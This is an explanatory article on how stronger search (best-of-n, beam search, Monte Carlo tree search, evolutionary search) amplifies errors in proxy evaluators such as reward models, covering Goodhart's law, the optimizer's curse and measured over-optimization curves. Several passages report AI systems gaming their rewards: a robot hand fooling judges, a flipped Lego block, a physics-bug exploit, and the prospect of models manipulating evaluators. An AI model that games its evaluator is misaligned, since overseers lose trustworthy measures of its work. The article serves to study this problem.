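# How Stronger Search Amplifies Proxy Errors and Uncovers Unanticipated Strategies

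## What search, evaluators and proxy scores are

In computer science, search means generating candidate solutions to a problem, scoring each one and keeping the best. Chess programs search over moves, and engineers search over designs. Developers now use language models in much the same way, with the model writing many answers and a second program picking one. Stronger search considers more candidates or looks further ahead, and it often finds better ones. But the score is usually a stand-in for what people want, and a stronger search also finds more candidates whose scores are too high.

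A user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A language model, called the *base model*, writes 100 candidate answers. A second model, called the *evaluator*, gives each answer a number, called the *proxy score*, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Engineers trained the evaluator on human ratings of earlier answers. An answer's *true value* is how well it meets the designers' real aim, which here means that it is correct and that a patient who followed it would be safe. A pharmacist would have to read all 100 answers to establish their true value, and the evaluator is there to avoid that work. If the winning answer scores 9.4, it may be the most accurate of the batch or a fluent wrong answer that the evaluator overrates, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *Over-optimization* is the range in which further search keeps raising the proxy score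 while the true value falls.

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks. The system sampled several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the code repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

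That procedure used two kinds of evaluator. A test suite is a program that checks a candidate by running it. The internal scoring model is a learned evaluator, and so is a *reward model*, which engineers usually train on human comparisons between outputs. Some evaluators score unfinished work. A *process reward model* scores the steps of a partial solution, and a *value function* estimates the eventual outcome from a given position. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "proxy" for learned evaluators, but also notes that an incomplete program check lets through more wrong candidates as the number of samples grows. So in search, a test suite with gaps is a proxy too. Where no reliable check exists, developers often ask a language model to grade the candidates. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls choosing among candidates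 this way a bottleneck, because the grades are noisy and biased.

### Four search methods

The medicine example uses *best-of-n sampling*, in which the base model produces n complete outputs, the evaluator scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Raising n makes the search stronger. The evaluator scores the outputs only after the base model has written them all, so one output's score doesn't affect how the model writes another.

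*Beam search* uses the evaluator earlier, while solutions are still partial. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each move is a whole reasoning step, roughly a paragraph. The system holds k partial solutions, and the base model writes k possible next steps for each, which gives k² candidates. The evaluator scores them all, and the system keeps the best k and repeats. With k = 4, every round scores 16 candidates and drops 12. The width k sets the strength of the search, and best-of-n is the special case with a single round. In *AIRL-S* (2025), the system instead starts with N first steps, keeps the best N/M and draws M continuations from each, so the pool stays at N candidates.

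Dropping partial solutions saves computation, but Hariri and colleagues point out that once the system has dropped every partial solution that could have led to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. Dropping is safe only if the check used never rejects a partial solution that could still lead to a correct answer, and learned evaluators generally come with no such guarantee.

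*Monte Carlo tree search* can return to options it has neglected. It grows a tree in which each node is a position (in a game, or in a half-written proof) and each branch is a possible next move. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, break each iteration into four phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm walks down the part of the tree it has already built, choosing a branch at each node.
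2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of that tree, it adds a new node.
3. Simulation. It plays on from the new node, often to the end of the game, and obtains a result.
4. Backpropagation. It uses the result to update the averages and visit counts of every node on the path.

The selection phase needs a rule for balancing branches that have done well against branches with few trials. A common one picks the branch with the largest value of

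$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where Q is the branch's average result so far, N is the number of visits to the parent node, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how much the search explores. A branch with few visits has a large second term, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. More iterations make the search stronger. An operator can stop it at any time and take the move with the best average.

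In a plain game-playing version, the rules of the game determine the result of each simulation, so that result is exact even though the simulated moves may be poor. This version was enough to raise Go programs from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, an advanced one. Later systems, including AlphaGo, added learned networks. When language-model researchers use the method, the score at the end of a simulation often comes from a learned evaluator, which makes the averages in the tree averages of proxy scores. In *AIRL-S*, for example, the evaluator is a process reward model that scores the finished solution.

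*Evolutionary search* works on a population of candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program copies candidates, changes the copies at random, and picks the parents of the next round. The evaluator is called the *fitness function*. To evolve a walking gait for a legged robot, a researcher might measure how far each controller carries the robot before it falls, and breed from those that went farthest. Larger populations and more generations make the search stronger. No separate model proposes candidates; new ones are randomly changed copies of those that scored well in the last round. An evaluator's mistake can therefore compound. If a flawed controller gets a high score, the next generation consists largely of variations on it.

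Search strength is hard to compare across the four methods. Hariri and colleagues list generated tokens, tree expansions, evaluator calls and elapsed time as possible units of budget, and argue against combining them into one number. They also distinguish search from letting a model think longer along a single line of reasoning. Longer reasoning also uses more computation, but it doesn't compare competing candidates, so it isn't search in the sense used here.

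### KL divergence

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a convenient measure of how strongly best-of-n selects. It compares the probability distribution of outputs returned after selection with the base model's distribution. Each returned output has a ratio, which is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the returned outputs. It is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

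OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, gives a simple case in a post on Goodhart's law. If a system keeps sampling until an output falls into some chosen set, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a single sample would have fallen there. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs thus costs about 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 is a slightly softer filter, since the best of 100 draws sometimes lies outside the top 1%. As long as no two outputs tie, the exact figure for best-of-n is

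$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that KL divergence gave clean trends within any one method, but they advise against using it to compare methods. A model's outputs can drift far from where they began in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding few nats.

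### Goodhart's law

The worry about proxies is older than machine learning. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down when someone starts using it "for control purposes." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

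*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that Goodhart's law covers. In its basic model, someone has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts only states of the world where the proxy exceeds a threshold. Best-of-n does roughly this, with a threshold that rises as n grows.

In the **regressional** variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that raises the score. Suppose two of the 100 answers about the medicines are equally good, but the evaluator happens to score one a point too high. That answer is chosen over the other, and its score overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, because when the noise is well behaved, a higher score still means a better answer on average.

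An **extremal** error occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may score length itself, and hard selection then favors answers far longer than anyone wants.

A **causal** proxy error occurs when acting on the world breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills and builds many in the windiest area. The windmills then slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.

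In an adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In the standard story, which may not be historical, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Causal Goodhart fits search less easily than the other variants. Gao and colleagues apply it to reward models with the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. If so, selecting long answers gains nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition requires an intervention, so they would count this example as a mistaken causal assumption that makes the regressional or extremal problem worse. Their definition seems more useful for best-of-n, which only chooses among existing outputs. It leaves regressional and extremal errors as the main concerns, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the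 decline they measured in true value under heavy selection to extremal errors. Adversarial effects require a base model that actively manipulates the evaluator. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the GPT-3-series models they used in 2022, and warned that their trends might no longer hold once models could do it.

### What a surprising high score can mean

A search sometimes returns a candidate that scores far above the rest and is unlike anything the designers had in mind. This can happen for three quite different reasons.

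The evaluator may have made an error, so that the candidate doesn't meet even the stated objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand trained on feedback from human judges to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the judges like a grasp.

A loophole occurs when the score is right but the objective is wrong. In a Lego task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward but did not stack the blocks.

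The remaining possibility is that search finds a good strategy nobody expected. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal in winning the game, which was the program's objective.

The search algorithm can't distinguish among the three because it receives only the score. People often can, using two checks. They first measure the stated objective again by independent means, such as a second camera angle on the hand. If the second measurement doesn't confirm the result, the evaluator was wrong. If it does, they check whether the outcome is what they wanted. An evaluator error calls for a better evaluator, while the Lego loophole calls for a more complete objective, such as one that also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face.

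The borders are not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues put such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. In one of their cases, a simulated robot exploited a bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. This is an evaluator error if one counts the simulator's physics as part of the measurement, or a loophole if one counts it as part of the task. The designers' purpose also matters. A researcher who uses Atari games only to compare learning algorithms may not mind a player that wins through a loophole. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution and sorted them along similar lines, with groups for misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs and results that exceeded expectations. They add that surprise depends on the experimenter, so hindsight makes many of these outcomes look more predictable than they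 were.

### Search at the time of use and training on a reward

Several of these examples, including the grasping hand and the Lego block, come from *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that adjusts a model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Search at the time of use uses extra computation to answer one question and does not change the base model, so an operator who suspects over-optimization can respond by lowering n. But if training has taught a model to exploit its evaluator, the behavior persists until further training removes it.

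Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can both run against the same evaluator, and Gao and colleagues compared them this way. Best-of-n stays close to the base model because it can return only answers that the base model would occasionally produce. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step, so the changes accumulate. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move around 10 nats from the base model before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per question to move that far. At modest budgets, best-of-n can still do better. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

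## Why choosing the highest score also selects for error

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the winning candidate's score tends to be too high even if the evaluator is unbiased. The errors may average to zero on every candidate, but choosing the highest score favors candidates whose scores happened to be raised by error.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that when analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that option should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average.

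The proof takes two steps. Let $v_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ its score, and assume that each score is right on average. The winning score is never lower than the score of the candidate that is truly best, so the winning score averages at least $v_{\text{best}}$. The winner's true value is never higher than $v_{\text{best}}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}] \;\ge\; v_{\text{best}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_{\text{win}}]$$

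The difference between the two ends is the expected disappointment. It is above zero whenever noise can lift another candidate over the best one. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or on their being independent. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a similar result for machine-learning models compared on one shared validation set, where the average inflation from picking the top model is never negative.

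With three equally good options and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 such options it is about 2. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their original paper, put it at 0.54 when the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they lie three apart and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. A batch of answers from one base model to one question will often look more like the equal case, where the expected disappointment is larger.

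### Normal truth, normal error

How much of a high score is real? Suppose the proxy score is $S = V + X$, where the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected true value of a candidate with score $s$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

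The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If both means are 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, and a candidate's expected true value is half its score.

With best-of-n, the winning score averages about 2.2 for n = 10, 3.5 for n = 100 and 4.6 for n = 1,000. On average, half of that score is the winner's true value (about 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3) and the other half is error. As n grows, the score therefore overstates the winner's true value by more, but the true value also rises, so search still helps even though it selects for error.

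Drawing more samples helps less and less, though. The largest of n standard normal draws averages at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. In this example, a million samples would raise the selected sample's true value only to about 3.4.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls noisier estimates further toward the average. Here that means halving every score, which gives the operator an unbiased forecast but leaves the ranking, and therefore the winner, unchanged. The correction changes the choice only when the evaluator is noisier on some candidates than on others. For example, a candidate with a score of 4 and error variance 3 has an expected true value of 1, while one with a score of 3 and error variance 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, so the lower-scoring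 candidate is the better choice.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to systems that repeatedly propose several changes, measure them and keep the best. It also considers systems that select changes with an acceptance test. Suppose a change does harm of size e, and the measurement has normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. If the system accepts only changes that measure as improvements, the measurements of the accepted changes are too high by an average of about 1.53e. Each accepted change does harm of size e, but on average it measures as a gain of about half that size.

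Under these assumptions, true value always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues point this out because true value fell in their own experiments, whose fitted curves appear in the next section. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong in practice.

### A rare flaw

A fall can occur when some candidates have a flaw that the evaluator scores very highly. In the example above, one candidate in 1,000 might have a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. In the question about the two medicines, that candidate might be a confident answer that cites a nonexistent safety study.

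An ordinary candidate has less than one chance in a trillion of scoring 10, so a flawed candidate wins whenever the batch contains one. A batch of $n$ candidates contains at least one flawed candidate with probability $p = 1 - 0.999^n$. The winner's expected true value is $(1-p)$ times the value in the example without the flaw, minus $5p$.

| n | Chance of a flawed winner | Average proxy score | Average true value without the flaw | Average true value with the flaw |
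|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

As the number of samples grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at about 1.3 with a little over 40 samples and then falls. Near the peak, one more sample raises the true value by about 0.006 through ordinary selection, while the added risk of a flawed winner lowers it by about the same amount. By 350 samples the system does worse than if it had returned its first answer, and with enough samples the true value approaches −5.

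This flaw would be hard to spot by testing the evaluator on ordinary samples, because over the whole population it lowers the correlation between proxy score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.65. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with three possible outputs. Two are common and acceptable to different degrees. The third appears 2% of the time and is the least acceptable, but a spurious component gives it the highest reward. Reward and acceptability correlate positively under ordinary sampling, but strong optimization still shifts probability onto the third output.

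### Heavy-tailed errors

The rare flaw is a single kind of mistake with a fixed size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider evaluators whose errors vary in size, with very large ones fairly common. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. The Pareto and log-normal distributions have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one.

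In one of their models, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's, the search accepts only candidates above a threshold, which then rises. The heavy-tail theorem has four conditions:

- The true value V has a finite mean.
- The error X is independent of V.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
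- V has a much lighter tail than X. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average for candidates picked at random, and all of the extra score is error. If the errors instead have a sufficiently light tail, and V is independent of X and has no upper limit, the average V among accepted candidates grows without bound.

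How strongly a high score indicates quality depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the threshold is 5, a good candidate of true value 2 needs an error above 3 to pass, and a mediocre one of true value 0 needs an error above 5. With standard normal errors, the good candidate is about 4,700 times as likely to pass, so passing is strong evidence of quality. With the Pareto tail $\Pr(X > x) = 1/x^3$, it is only 4.6 times as likely. Raising the threshold increases the good candidate's advantage when errors are normal, but in the Pareto case the ratio falls to 1.06 at a threshold of 100, where passing is almost no evidence of quality.

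### Why a limit on KL divergence doesn't help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually penalize KL divergence from the base model, hoping to keep outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail. If the rewards for the base model's outputs have a heavy tail, then for any KL limit, however small, and any reward target, however high, some model stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target.

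The construction makes the model produce outputs with enormous rewards, but very rarely. Suppose the base model's rewards have the Pareto tail above, and alter the model so that it scores over 1,000 once in 100 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by more than 10, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats. Scoring over 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, $\Pr(X > x) = e^{-x}$, both changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case the altered model is nearly identical to the base model, so if true value has a light tail, its average can hardly improve.

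This part of the argument doesn't require error and true value to be independent. But it shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues don't think ordinary training with a KL penalty would usually find them. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could allow the true value to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. Under that constraint, once the average reward is large, a model can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up a little quality everywhere else.

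Best-of-n can't make such a targeted change, since it never multiplies the probability of an output by more than n. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that if the probability of a reward beyond t shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scaling, the average proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. A normal distribution has θ = 2, and θ below 1 allows heavy tails, though not as heavy as those of a Pareto distribution. For training, they propose limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence, because it penalizes large increases in the probability of any one output more severely. Both results limit how far the proxy score can inflate, but they don't guarantee that the selected outputs are good, and the return to the average under a rising threshold is still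 possible.

### What real reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues then measured two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic base model than a random string generator.

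Sampling is a poor way to find extreme values, so the researchers also ran an optimizer that searches directly for token sequences with high reward. The sequences it found were so improbable under Llama that exploiting them would require a large divergence from Llama for little extra reward. A model that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

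These two reward models show little sign of the heavy tails that the theorem needs. The evidence is limited because the optimizer covered only a tiny part of the space of sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, over-optimization shouldn't happen, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of true value, since the outputs that the evaluator overrates most may have features that make them bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

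### Features the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a mechanism that produces this kind of dependence without any noise. People care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but the proxy covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point, increasing one means reducing another.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, and limits on users' attention and screen space hold the sum of the four squares to 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they reward only revenue and engagement quality.

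Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. The system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the measured attributes. At first this raises the true value, because those two started low. When all four reach 5, the true value peaks at 20. The proxy score is only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The proxy score is then at its maximum of 14.1, and the true value has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

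Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could raise the proxy score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on a measured one. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee the first condition. These results do not depend on the choice of optimization algorithm.

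The model assumes that optimization runs to its limit, which it does not in best-of-n with a few hundred samples, and that the attributes compete. In a 100-word answer about two medicines, a sentence of reassurance takes the place of a warning, so an evaluator that rewards reassurance and ignores warnings will select against warnings. A longer answer may have room for both, so it does less damage if the evaluator ignores warnings.

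Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, any increase in the proxy score also increases true value, but this requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can regularly revise the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the system moves slowly between revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

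### When gains shrink and when they reverse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a criterion for best-of-n that covers noise, flaws and omitted features alike. Rank all the outputs that the base model could produce for a question by proxy score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at rank u. Then the expected true value of the winner is

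$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. More samples can lower the expected true value, V(n), only if Q falls somewhere. The decline that matters is near the top, because a search with n samples depends mostly on roughly the top 1/n of the ranking. In the rare-flaw example, Q rises through 99.9% of the ranking and then drops to −5.

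When errors are independent of true value, the tail of the error distribution determines the shape of Q. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where true values have an upper limit, such as answers that are either right or wrong. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, which have an exponential tail, it levels off. For example, if half the answers are correct, a correct answer adds 1 to the score and the errors have scale 1, accuracy never exceeds 73%, however many answers are sampled. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true value eventually returns to the base model's average, even if a moderate amount of search first raises it.

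That return can be very slow. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the true value peaked and fell within 512 samples. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Independent errors can remove the benefit of searching, but they can't make the result worse, on average, than picking at random. If the error has the same distribution for every candidate, a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. The result can drop below the random level, as it does with the rare flaw, only if the errors depend on the true value.

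Choosing the highest score can favor bad candidates even when the errors are normal and average zero. Suppose half the candidates are good, with true value 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with true value 0 and an error standard deviation of 2. A candidate that scores 2 is twice as likely to be good as bad. A score of 6 requires an error of five standard deviations from a good candidate but only three from a bad one, so a candidate with that score is about 1,500 times more likely to be bad. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors, the winner's true value converges to whichever value has the largest error variance. In simulations where the worst candidates had the noisiest scores, best-of-n did worse than random selection, in one case even though the evaluator had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

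In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and the evaluator is exact except on candidates with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors have variance 4. Almost every extreme score then comes from one of these middling candidates. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected candidates approaches a finite limit, which the paper gives as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range. If the errors were independent of true value and had equally light tails, the average would keep rising indefinitely.

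Errors can also correlate across candidates, which is less harmful. If the evaluator overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. In the normal example with n = 100, making half of the error variance common to all candidates raises the winner's true value from 1.8 to 2.0, because less noise distorts the ranking. By contrast, if half the variance in true value is common to the batch, the winner's advantage falls to 1.0, because the candidates differ less in quality.

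Which case applies to actual reward models seems to depend on the task. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public pools of 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing Python code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the pool as a whole. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, did best with no selection. The remaining combinations look safer, but only up to 32 samples. A flaw that occurs once in 1,000 answers would usually not appear in a pool that small, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a decline beyond its size.

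## Best-of-n sampling against reward models: what was measured

Pools of 32 answers per question are too small to show the effects of heavy selection. Measuring how true value changes as the pool grows into the thousands requires judging thousands of answers to each question, which is too expensive with human judges. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges, and later studies have reused their design.

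### A reward model in place of human judges

The stand-in, or *gold reward model*, has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In the experiment, the gold model's score is the true value by definition.

A base model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n to choose answers by proxy score and checked the gold score of each winner. They scaled gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, with the base model's average answer at 0.

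The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the gold model should likewise be too complex for the proxy to capture.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

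### Why the KL formula needs no reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, using the formula from the introduction. It follows from the density of the winner's rank, $n u^{n-1}$, given in the previous section. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by this factor, and the KL divergence is the factor's average logarithm over the winners:

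$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner of n draws. The formula gives the same result whether the evaluator is excellent or assigns scores at random, so KL divergence measures how strongly the system selects, not how well.

The divergence formula fails when outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. This happens, for instance, when a base model has only two possible answers, each equally likely. Paragraph-length answers rarely repeat, so the formula should be close to the true divergence for them, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

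### The fitted curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score of the winner follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly the curve bends down. Each proxy has its own a and b. The formula has no derivation behind it; the researchers chose it because it fit. They settled on it with data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

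For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = a/(2b) = 2, a KL divergence of 4.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples per question. The curve is very flat near its peak, and the gold score stays within 5% of its maximum from 30 to 1,000 samples. An operator who tested only that range would see a plateau and might not suspect a decline. The peak's position is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak by a quarter but moves it from about 150 samples to about 1,400.

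Proxy scores rose throughout, roughly in proportion to d, though Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fit them well. They interpret b as mostly extremal error. If the proxy score's initial slope is greater than a, they interpret the difference as regressional error.

A different curve, d(a − b ln d), best fit the reinforcement learning results. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

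### Proxy size, data and the size of the base model

Larger proxies were more robust to best-of-n sampling. With the base model and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as the proxy grew. This let the researchers predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and didn't follow the trend.

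More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693 on this task, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Repeating the same data barely helped, with four passes giving 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

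Gao and colleagues compared base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models. The more capable model therefore did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, contrary to what one might expect. They tried only these two sizes and did not test a base model that deliberately writes for the evaluator.

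### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the search may spend. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, sets the limit.

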